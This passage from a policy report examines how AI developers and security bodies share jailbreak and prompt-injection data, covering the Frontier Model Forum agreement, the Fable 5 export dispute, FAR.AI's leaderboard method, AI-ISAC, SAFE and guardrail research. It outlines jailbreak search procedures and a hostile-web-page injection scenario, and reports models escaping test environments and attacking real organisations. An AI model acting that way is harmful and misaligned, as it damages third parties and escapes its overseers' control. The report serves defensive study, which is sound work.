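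Pliny has said that a delay is acceptable, and Anthropic's terms allow the company to publish what participants submit. They still disagree about who decides when the data comes out. Anthropic could compromise by promising, before its next contest, to retest each successful jailbreak every few months and publish the harmless parts once it no longer works on the main developers' models.

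## The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict what their bounty participants may tell other companies, but the two can exchange jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to "frontier" models, the most capable ones.

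### What members may share, and for what purposes

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information:

- flaws in models, including jailbreaks and other ways around safeguards
- threats, such as people who try to break into or tamper with a model, and their methods
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack

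Sharing is voluntary and covers only serious risks to national security and public safety. A jailbreak that produces insults would probably fall outside the agreement, and so would many of the prompt injections in Gray Swan's Arena, such as one that hides a message about a deadline.

Before the agreement, the Forum notified researchers at its other members when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse. The two companies had little to lose from this, since they were publishing the findings anyway. Sharing under the agreement is harder because it also covers information that a member would not publish.

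The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all limited to safety and security. A member that receives a jailbreak may use it to test its own models or improve its filters. It may also close a known gap by generating synthetic training data, the method Anthropic used for its classifiers.

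Safety and commercial purposes are not always easy to separate. Microsoft, for example, sells a guardrail, and using a rival's jailbreaks to improve it would make customers safer and also give Microsoft a better product to sell. The published list does not make clear whether the agreement allows this.

### Why rivals need legal terms first

The Forum spent a year working with members' experts and lawyers before the firms signed. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on prices or agreeing to limit what they sell, and regulators are suspicious when rivals exchange commercially sensitive information.

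If Anthropic tells OpenAI that one of its unreleased models is unusually good at cyberattacks, OpenAI learns something about a competitor's future product. If both companies then delay a release, a regulator might ask whether each made its own safety decision or they agreed to hold back products. Narrow categories of shareable information and a list of permitted uses help the companies show that they exchanged the information for safety.

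Sharing attack data can also expose intellectual property. To explain why a jailbreak worked, a company may have to describe how its filter works, and a competitor could then copy the filter. The attacks may also have been expensive to collect. In the earlier example of five vendors, limiting how recipients can use shared data reduces the 3 units that a vendor loses by sharing, while the others still gain their protection.

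These terms have not removed all the legal doubt. In June 2026, more than a year after the members signed, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee that companies need clear guidance on what they may share under antitrust and export-control law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Export controls could matter because a successful jailbreak may produce technical details about weapons, and the law can restrict sharing such details, including with foreign employees.

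Meserole also asked when information that companies volunteer to the government might become public. Gal-Or and Ghose described the same worry in 2005.

### What the Forum says members exchanged

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information about security flaws, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. The word "repositories" suggests they exchanged whole collections as well as individual reports. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. In May the Forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but did not describe any.

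This is some evidence against the bleakest prediction of Gordon and colleagues, whose model had firms sharing nothing unless someone made them. It is hard to say more. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three publications about the agreement, and none of them gives:

- the number of jailbreaks that members exchanged
- the delay between finding a jailbreak and sharing it
- the firms that contributed
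- any measured effect on a model's security

A repository might contain 50 jailbreaks or 50,000, and many of them might already be public. One member might supply most of the data, since the published terms, unlike the Cyber Threat Alliance's, set no minimum contribution. Sharing a jailbreak within a day can help another company prevent harm on its model, but after six months the jailbreak may be useful only for training.

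The Forum has good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, but this doesn't explain why it withholds the totals. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) ask members to use the channel heavily and publish how much they use it. Publishing figures for each company might discourage sharing, because a company that reported many flaws in its own models would look careless. Publishing combined figures for all six would avoid this.

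In the June testimony, Meserole urged sharing bodies to focus on "signal rather than volume". This is sensible advice, given how many duplicates the antivirus laboratories sent each other. But a count of shared jailbreaks would still help if the Forum also reported how many were new to the recipients.

Meserole also wanted policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, arguing that trust takes time to build. The Forum runs one of those channels, so it would benefit from this policy. Without figures, Congress could not judge how well the channel works.

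### Reporting duties and the dispute over Fable 5

The Forum warns governments against rules that would require companies to report information to a regulator because they shared it with other companies. It argues that companies would then share less, particularly about near misses and other early signs of trouble. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a related fear that a written record of a jailbreak could help someone sue the developer.

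A dispute between two members in June 2026 showed how damaging a report can be. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called US officials two days later about a way around the model's safeguards, as did at least five other companies. Hellard writes in *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* that Amazon had reportedly told Anthropic first.

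The government imposed export controls the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality immediately, so it withdrew the model from everyone. It restored access on 1 July.

Anthropic argues that the finding was minor because many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the shutdown by pausing access or fixing the problem instead of dismissing it. Anthropic later trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

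Neither Anthropic nor Axios mentions the Forum, so it is unclear whether Amazon used the agreement. The case gives some support to the Forum's warning, since a company that has lost its best model for almost three weeks may hesitate to tell five competitors about its next jailbreak. But the government's intervention also produced a stronger safeguard, which a private exchange between companies might not have done.

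Governments could protect sharing between companies and still require incident reports. If the duty to report depends only on an incident's severity, a company must report a serious incident whether or not it tells the Forum, so it gains nothing by withholding the incident from its peers. This is compatible with the Forum's own advice to tie reporting duties to specific thresholds or types of harm.

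The dispute also led to more openness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's new programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no confidentiality agreement and lets researchers tell other affected developers about the jailbreaks they find. They attribute this to outside pressure because Anthropic's programme for biological threats is still closed.

Companies also began to agree on how to rate jailbreaks. Anthropic's severity scale came first, and the Forum proposed its own rating system in November. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws. A common scale could help members decide which shared jailbreaks to fix first.

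### Sharing information about copied models

Members have also used the Forum to protect their business. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation is training a model on another model's answers so that it acquires some of the same abilities. It is adversarial when a developer does this on a large scale and against the other company's terms of service.

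OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seem to have organised their sharing about distillation quickly. All three published complaints about distillation in February 2026, the same month the Frontier Model Forum issued a brief on it, and by early April they were sharing information. The general agreement came 20 months after the Forum's launch, but the two timelines are not fairly comparable because by 2026 the Forum had already built the legal and technical system for sharing.

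Companies probably share more readily when their own revenue is at stake, but greed may not be the only reason. A company that shares a jailbreak may reveal a weakness in its own product and help a competitor improve. Sharing the signs of a copying attempt gives away much less, and all three companies benefit if the copying stops. The antivirus laboratories were in a similar position because they also had a common enemy.

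Stopping the copying also has a safety rationale, because, as Meserole points out, distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, and anyone can misuse the copy if its developer releases it openly. The companies therefore have both commercial and safety reasons to cooperate, and it is impossible to tell from the speed of their cooperation which mattered more. Comparing the number of reports members exchanged about copying with the number about jailbreaks would help, but the Forum publishes neither.

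Sharing information about distillation may carry more legal risk than exchanging jailbreaks, because three leading companies cooperating against competitors is closer to what competition law is meant to prevent. Meserole told Congress that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable", which suggests that the Forum is unsure where the legal limits are.

### What FAR.AI's leaderboard can and cannot test

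If sharing works well, one would expect members' models to resist jailbreaks that other members already know how to block. The research non-profit FAR.AI, which Gleave heads, published a comparison in July 2026 that offers a partial check. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested models from three Forum members and one outsider, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), as follows:

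1. They gathered 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.
2. They prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.
3. They tried every attack on every model with 8 requests from each field. An attack stayed in the test for a given model and field if it worked on at least half of them.
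4. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests per field, again requiring success on half.
5. They ran the survivors on all 72 requests in the field. An attack that worked on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

Three automated graders scored each response, which counted as a successful jailbreak only if all three judged it one. On 600 responses that people had also labelled, the graders missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts. The counts in the table are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

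| Model | Developer | In the Forum? | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Yes | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Yes | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Yes | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | No | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and searches at random. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results, cautions that the two models with no universal jailbreaks are not certified secure. The test left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, and these can work better against strong defences.

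Membership does not guarantee even basic protection. Sixteen months after the agreement, Google's model was vulnerable to combinations of well-known attack techniques that failed against two other members' models.

The test results don't show whether sharing works. The test included only one company from outside the Forum, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence. If two of the four models had failed at random, SpaceXAI's would have been one of them half the time. The test did not include Amazon, Meta or Microsoft.

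The choice of attacks is a bigger problem, because sharing should help most with new attacks that only one company has found, and the test contained few if any of those. Google did not need the Forum to learn about techniques that were already public, so its poor result probably reflects how it built its safeguards more than what other members told it. Timm and colleagues attribute the two strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, and say that developers have publicly described the methods that would close the gap.

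The models also differ in age. Meserole lists Gemini 3.1 among the leading models at the start of 2026, whereas Fable 5 came out in June. Age may not explain much, because the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks. Companies outside the Forum can also improve. The expert-chosen attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on SpaceXAI's previous model and none on Grok 4.5, although Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four fields.

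The Forum could run a much better test. When a member finds a group of new jailbreaks, the Forum could try them all on every member's models, share a random half immediately and hold back the rest for a month. If the shared half became much less effective than the rest, sharing would be the likely reason. The delay would carry some risk, so the Forum would have to leave the most dangerous jailbreaks out of the test.

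### Who is left out

The agreement excludes smaller developers, academics and the people who run open-weight models. Smaller developers may need the data most, because they can't afford much testing of their own. Academics could use it to develop defences for everyone.

Open-weight models are a harder case because, as FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* notes, developers cannot patch released copies. But a company that runs one can still add a filter, and would need example attacks to train that filter.

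The Forum replies that it began with frontier companies because they work most directly on these risks, and that a narrow group can exchange information its members will use. It plans to admit other frontier developers, explore sharing with governments, and distribute safety tools more widely. In February it said some of these tools would be too sensitive to publish.

This is a reasonable defence of the starting point. The agreement mainly concerns weapons and serious cyberattacks, so a small company with a customer-service chatbot loses less than it would if Lakera or Gray Swan withheld everything. A leak is also more likely in a larger group. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking a collection, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five recipients and 45% with 30.

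The case for excluding developers is weaker when their models could help someone make a weapon. Timm and colleagues point out that an attacker refused by one model can try another. Members' safeguards therefore achieve less if an outsider's capable model is easy to jailbreak. Reporting flaws to outsiders does not always work. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Membership might at least lead such a company to assign someone to read these reports.

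It is not clear whether the Forum has begun to expand. Meserole still counted six members in June, and the Forum's page on the agreement lists no update after the May brief. Meanwhile, three of the members are planning a separate standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) says it is modelled on FINRA, which US brokerage firms fund to regulate themselves. Such a body could require developers to fix known jailbreaks, which the Forum's voluntary agreement does not do, but neither report says the body would share attack data.

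The Forum could help some outsiders without admitting them. FAR.AI published a redacted version of its leaderboard report and offers the full one to governments, frontier developers and established security researchers. Applicants must give their name, organisation and intended use. The Forum could offer its test datasets on similar terms. Small developers without a research record would probably still not qualify, so a broader scheme such as SAFE would have to reach them.

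## AI-ISAC and SAFE: two wider sharing schemes

The Frontier Model Forum's channel reaches only six companies, and two other proposals would include many more. The US government plans an AI-ISAC, an information sharing and analysis center for AI security, but does not appear to have launched it. A coalition of technology companies has drafted rules for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, whose members would report incidents involving AI agents. SAFE was still a draft in September 2026.

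### The government's plan

The Trump administration proposed the AI-ISAC in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 and assigned it to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Cybersecurity Dive notes that it would be the first such centre for a technology instead of an industry. This makes some sense, because a hospital and a power company belong to different ISACs, but both may use assistants built on the same model, and a flaw in that model affects both.

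AI companies would probably use the centre to exchange information about threats and brief the government. Federal agencies could then warn businesses and the operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water. Cybersecurity Dive lists the threats as sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware, and vulnerabilities in AI models. Only the last concerns attacks on AI systems. In the other two, someone uses AI to attack an ordinary target, and the warning would describe an email or a malicious file. The AI-ISAC could therefore be useful without handling jailbreaks.

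The latest detailed official statements came on 3 February 2026, when Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), told reporters that a draft memo with a couple of options was circulating within the government and that he knew of no launch date. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that he also wanted to avoid duplicating what private companies already had. He hoped to get the design right so that the industry would not later create "a separate, parallel group".

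CISA has since lost influence over AI policy. It is part of the Department of Homeland Security, which was to lead the AI-ISAC. By May, CISA had only a minor role in the government's response to AI models that are good at hacking, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), and an industry source said the agency lacked resources and leadership.

In October President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and infrastructure operators. In *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, Geller (2026) found no sign of CISA in the project. A month later, CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts said the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators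 without CISA.

The task force might take over the AI-ISAC, since one of its three subcommittees deals with incident reporting. It has not announced plans to do so.

### A faster channel for software flaws

The government set up a different AI security exchange much more quickly. An executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in mid-July. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that Gold Eagle includes developers of open-source models. It had already begun to receive reports, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

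Gold Eagle handles flaws that AI systems find in ordinary software. It coordinates the search so that companies do not duplicate work, checks the flaws and helps to distribute patches. The executive order does not mention jailbreaks, and the process suits them poorly because they usually have no complete patch. But Gold Eagle shows that the government can create an exchange in about six weeks when it has a deadline and a well-defined task, neither of which the AI-ISAC has had.

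### A private body with the same name

A private organisation called the AI-ISAC already exists. It announced its launch in October 2025, three months after the Action Plan, in *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (AI-ISAC, 2025). Its host, an association for information-sharing organisations called the International Association of Certified ISAOs, has its headquarters at Kennedy Space Center in Florida.

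The two are easy to confuse because the private body says its mission is to "unify government, industry, and research" and both speakers at its launch event used to work for the Department of Homeland Security. But the announcement names no government agency as a sponsor and no AI developer as a member.

The private AI-ISAC also has a broad remit, covering physical, undersea and space threats as well as cyber and AI threats. Its announcement does not mention jailbreaks or prompt injections, and nothing suggests that it holds a substantial collection of attack data.

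### The case for using existing centers

IT-ISAC, the center for information technology companies, argues that the government does not need to create a new one for AI. It says AI is only one of many tools attackers use, and there is no separate ISAC for phishing or custom malware. In its view, a center is useful partly because it looks at all the threats to its members together and can tell them which matter most. IT-ISAC already has forums for discussing AI threats, and it points out that the government could send it intelligence about them today.

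This is a good argument about attacks that use AI. A bank needs to block a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it, and the banks' own center is well placed to warn its members.

The argument is weaker when the AI system is the target. A jailbreak affects the model's developer and its customers in every industry, and a center for water companies probably lacks staff who can test whether the jailbreak still works. IT-ISAC could do this testing and pass the results to other centers, which would provide much of what the government wants from an AI-ISAC without the cost of a new organisation. IT-ISAC has an interest in that outcome, because a new center might compete with it for members and attention.

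### Legal protection under the 2015 Act

Before sharing attack data through any of these bodies, a company will want to know whether it could be sued for doing so. The main protection in the United States is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, observes that the administration's approach to AI threats, including the planned AI-ISAC, relies heavily on the voluntary cooperation this law makes possible.

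The Act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with each other or the federal government for cybersecurity purposes. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) explains that the Act also protects companies from liability for certain kinds of monitoring and sharing. Other provisions exempt the exchange of indicators between companies from antitrust law, and exempt indicators given to the government from disclosure under freedom-of-information law. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat.

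Suppose a hostile email makes a bank's AI assistant send customers' records to an attacker. If the bank shares the email with other banks, the Act should protect it from lawsuits over doing so, but it does not protect the bank from customers who sue because their records leaked.

#### Does a jailbreak count as a threat indicator?

A threat indicator can be information that describes a way to defeat a "security control". The Act defines these as controls that protect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or the information in it. The hostile email fits the definition of a threat indicator well, because it defeated whatever was meant to keep the records confidential.

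It is less clear whether the Act covers jailbreaks. If a user gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, no private data leaks and the system keeps running normally. The Act also excludes actions that only violate a consumer product's terms of service, and a court might see many jailbreaks that way. A developer could plausibly argue that its guardrail is a technical control and that a model giving forbidden answers has lost its integrity, but a cautious lawyer would not want to rely on that argument.

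The Act's protection is therefore clearest for prompt injections that expose data, and least certain for the weapons jailbreaks that Anthropic and OpenAI pay most for. If jailbreaks count as indicators, the Act would resolve some of the antitrust and public-records questions that Meserole raised in Congress for the Frontier Model Forum. Congress could remove the doubt by adding jailbreaks to the Act's definition of an indicator when it next renews the law.

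#### A law on short extensions

The Act first has to stay in force. FDD's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026) recounts that it lapsed in September 2025. Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, and the extension passed in September 2026 ends on 11 December. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, reports that the Act has lapsed a handful of times in two years, and that a spending bill introduced in the House on 8 December would briefly extend it again.

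Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The Trump administration also wants a multi-year renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has insisted that a long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). Paul is due to give up the chair next year, which may make a long renewal easier.

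Short extensions are a particular problem for new sharing schemes, because a company's lawyers can hardly base a lasting agreement on a law that may expire in a few months.

#### Is legal risk the real obstacle?

The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, thinks companies exaggerate the legal risk, and its *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) calls the legal roadblocks "a myth". US competition authorities have long held that legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information does not break antitrust law, because technical details of attacks are unlike prices or sales figures. The group thinks the main problem is that government-run exchanges do not give companies useful information quickly enough.

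The reassurance about antitrust does not help a company that fears a privacy lawsuit or the publication of its records. But the group may well be right that better information would attract more members. The Act's lapses offer a way to investigate this. If companies shared about as much during a lapse as before it, the lack of protection probably wasn't what kept them from sharing more.

#### The gap in ANCHOR-CI

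CISA's new council for critical infrastructure, ANCHOR-CI, does not solve the liability problem. It replaces the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a forum for companies and officials that dated from 2006. The Department of Homeland Security dismantled the old council in March 2025.

Andersen said in February that the replacement would let CISA convene working groups on particular topics, so one could presumably cover AI. But an agency cannot protect companies from lawsuits just by creating a council. A company that describes a jailbreak at a meeting would still have to rely on the 2015 Act for protection, and it is unclear whether the Act is in force and covers jailbreaks.

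On 12 November, the White House task force discussed how to encourage infrastructure operators to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. It did not adopt a rule or a new protection, according to EconoTimes.

### What SAFE members would have to do

SAFE comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that technology companies formed on 27 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Four days after the alliance formed, Anthropic reported that three of its models had attacked real organisations during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. The alliance grew from about two dozen members to more than 120 in its first week or so, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

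Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting of the SAFE proposal. The Linux Foundation published the draft for comment on 4 August in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which compared SAFE to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports so that the industry can learn from them.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists the events that members would have to report. They must report an AI system that:

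- accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised

Members would also report certain near misses. A company could not avoid reporting by saying that it or its agent had thought the target was simulated. This rule is clearly a response to the July incidents.

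Suppose a company's purchasing agent reads a hostile web page, follows the instructions hidden there and breaks into a supplier's database. Under the draft terms described by Axios and Cybersecurity Dive, the company would have to do the following:

1. It preserves the evidence, including the prompts, the record of the agent's actions, and the permissions and credentials that the agent had.
2. It tells the supplier as soon as possible. If there is a credible chance that customers' data was exposed, it notifies those customers within 72 hours.
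3. It sends SAFE a first, confidential report within four business days.
4. It publishes a preliminary account of the facts within 30 days, unless there are security, legal or investigative reasons not to.
5. It provides an update on its remedies within 90 days.

SAFE would compare the report with others, look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them. For example, if several agents had broken into databases using passwords they did not need for their work, SAFE might recommend stricter limits on agents' access.

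SAFE's 30-day deadline is shorter than 0DIN's 120 days for flaws in applications, but a SAFE member could meet it by describing what happened without publishing the text that caused it. 0DIN publishes the flaw itself. The exceptions are also broad enough that a reluctant company could often find a reason to delay. The 90-day deadline is for an update, so the company need not have fixed the problem by then.

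Government agencies could join SAFE as "non-controlling observers", but it is unclear whether they could read the confidential reports. If regulators could, a company might treat a report to SAFE as a report to the government and write it much more cautiously.

### Why companies might not report to SAFE

SAFE has no safe harbour, a rule that would protect companies from legal consequences when they report an incident. By contrast, the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report promptly, which gives pilots a selfish reason to report their own mistakes.

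A SAFE member would instead document how its own agent broke into another company's computers, and keep the evidence. The 2015 Act might protect the member from a lawsuit over sharing details of the attack, but not from one over the break-in. The June executive order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to access computers illegally. An accidental break-in would probably not be a crime, because the main hacking law requires intent or knowledge, but the victim could still sue.

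In August, before any company had to file a report under the scheme, an Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. But a company's willingness to join a coalition is weak evidence that it will disclose an embarrassing incident within four business days.

Another weakness is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined SAFE by 4 August, and it is unclear whether any has joined since. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, SAFE would not receive reports from the developers involved in the incidents that led to its creation. Companies that use those developers' models could still report what their own agents did, but would know less about why the models behaved that way.

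Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the alliance and the Frontier Model Forum. They could pass general lessons between the two groups, though the Forum's agreement would probably stop them from sharing another member's jailbreaks.

As of early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still described SAFE as a request for comments, so its terms may change.

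### Whether either scheme would release withheld attacks

The schemes deal with different kinds of information, and most of it is not attack data.

| Scheme | Status | What it would carry | Would it include attack texts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI-ISAC | Proposed in July 2025 | Warnings about attacks that use AI and about flaws in AI models | Possibly, if members offered them |
| Private AI-ISAC | Launched in October 2025 | Threat intelligence of many kinds | No stated plan |
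| Gold Eagle | Receiving reports by July 2026 | Software flaws and patches | No |
| SAFE | Draft published in August 2026 | Reports of incidents and near misses | Perhaps some from incidents |

SAFE's reporting duty would cover almost none of the attack collections that vendors and developers now withhold. Gray Swan and Lakera collected their attacks in simulations and games, where no attempt broke into anyone else's system. Most of the jailbreaks that 0DIN and the AI developers buy would not qualify either, because researchers usually find them before they cause an incident.

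Some reports to SAFE would not involve an attack on a model. In the July incidents, the models attacked other organisations during tests, apparently without any outsider tricking them. These cases matter for agent safety, but they would not help a guardrail company recognise prompt injections.

Evidence from an incident caused by prompt injection would be unusually valuable because it would include a text that worked, the system it worked on and the harm it did, whereas a competition can only imitate real conditions. But there would be few such incidents. If each of 120 members reported two a year, SAFE would gather 240 successful attacks a year, compared with 8,648 from one Gray Swan competition. Members must preserve the prompts, but it is not clear that they would have to send them to SAFE.

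Other defenders might benefit more from what SAFE publishes. The Linux Foundation says SAFE could release reusable tests and detection rules where appropriate. After the purchasing agent incident, for example, SAFE could write a new hostile web page that exploits the same weakness and let other companies test their agents with it. A small company with no attack data could use this test immediately, and nobody would have to publish the original attack.

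The AI-ISAC could cover a wider range of attacks, because it is planned to include flaws in AI models whether or not they have caused an incident. But members would probably not have to share their collections of attack data, and a guardrail vendor with legal protection would still have commercial reasons to withhold its collection.

A relay that passes individual flaw reports to every affected developer would fill part of the gap. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* says that many jailbreaks now end up on social media instead. But a relay would depend on new reports from the people who find jailbreaks, so it would not give others access to the collections companies already have.

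The government could still design the AI-ISAC to attract some of that data. It could require a minimum contribution, as the Cyber Threat Alliance does, and give full access only to members that meet it. Vendors would probably start by sharing attacks their guardrails had caught in customers' traffic. The centre would need staff who could tell new attacks from near copies of old ones.

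## Experiments on whether more attack data makes better defences

The sharing schemes described so far are based on the assumption that more attack data leads to better defences. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption, and the benefit seems to depend on whether the extra data contains new techniques or only more examples of familiar ones.

### Learning from a few examples

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a guardrail can learn to block a new jailbreak after seeing it once. They used six jailbreak techniques against three language models, each behind the same guardrail, and worked as follows:

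1. They gave the defender one successful example of each technique.
2. A language model summarised how the example worked, then wrote new jailbreaks in the same style for other harmful requests. It made about 1,000 attempts per technique.
3. They trained the guardrail on these jailbreaks and on ordinary user messages, and set its threshold to keep refusals at their original rate.
4. They tested it on new attacks that used the same techniques, and on variants it had not seen, such as a known attack with an extra layer of disguise.

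The update cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for the known techniques and by 93.6% for the unseen variants. Text-matching rules written by a model also did well on the known attacks, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants than the update did.

Generating more attack examples made the guardrail much more effective. When Peng and colleagues trained it on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks succeeded 12% of the time across both tests, compared with about 1.3% when they used 1,000 generated attempts per technique.

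A thousand attacks that use the same technique may therefore help a defender little more than one good example would. If so, anyone who holds attack data could help others a great deal by sharing one or two examples of each technique, much as Gray Swan did with its 27 strategies.

However, Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, and nobody tried to find a way past the updated guardrail. They also assume that a developer notices successful jailbreaks soon after they happen. Their method is of little use if a single harmful answer could cause a disaster.

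Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has used a similar method in a commercial guardrail since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes how its staff confirm a new threat and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then use these examples to write about 4,000 training samples. Half the samples are harmless but resemble the attacks, so that the guardrail doesn't learn, for example, to block everything written in classical Chinese. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further help from staff.

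Sangfor's results also show that training on other attack techniques did little to help a guardrail detect harmful requests disguised in mathematical notation. Updates for five other threats raised its score on these requests only from 58 to 69 out of 100, on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. The update for the threat itself raised the score to 97. A defender may therefore remain exposed to a technique it has never seen, however many other attacks it has trained on.

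Sangfor's staff find some new techniques in research papers and on security forums, so its customers benefit when others publish them. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that automates this search. Every week or month, the system looks for popular jailbreak datasets and new papers, copies attacks from the datasets and summarises the techniques in the papers. A company with no attack data of its own could use such a system. But popularity is a poor guide to quality, as HiddenLayer's complaints about well-known datasets show, and an attacker could publish mislabelled data in the hope that defenders would download it.

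### How quickly old data loses value

Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how a jailbreak detector's performance changes over time. They assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated February to December 2023, then trained a detector on the first month's data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

The old data remained largely useful, since the detector still caught more than 94% of jailbreaks at the end. But a guardrail that screens millions of messages needs a very low error rate. Retraining the detector every week reduced its misses from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. The detector labelled the new prompts itself, which worked as well as having people label all of them.

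A vendor with many customers can therefore use its own traffic to keep its guardrail current, without buying or exchanging attacks. A newcomer doesn't have that traffic. Publishing a collection of old attacks would help the newcomer get started, but the newcomer would still need recent prompts to keep up.

Self-labelling works only while jailbreaks change gradually, because a detector that doesn't recognise a new kind of attack will label it harmless and then be trained on that wrong label. A report from another company would be most useful then. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector, so its accuracy might fall faster against real attackers.

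### What 0DIN's purchased attacks add

0DIN's own staff ran the most direct test of private data. In *SusFactor*, Silverstein, Golub and colleagues trained the company's detector on 68,935 prompts, of which 3,426 were attacks from the bounty programme. The rest, about 15,500 other attacks and 50,000 harmless prompts, came from public datasets. They then trained a second version without the bounty attacks and compared the two.

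JailbreakBench, the main test, had 338 successful attacks and 100 harmless prompts. WildGuardTest, a second public test, had 1,699 prompts. AUC measures how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless prompts.

| Measure | With purchased attacks | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench attacks missed | 12.1% | 77.5% |
| JailbreakBench harmless prompts flagged | 9.0% | 1.0% |
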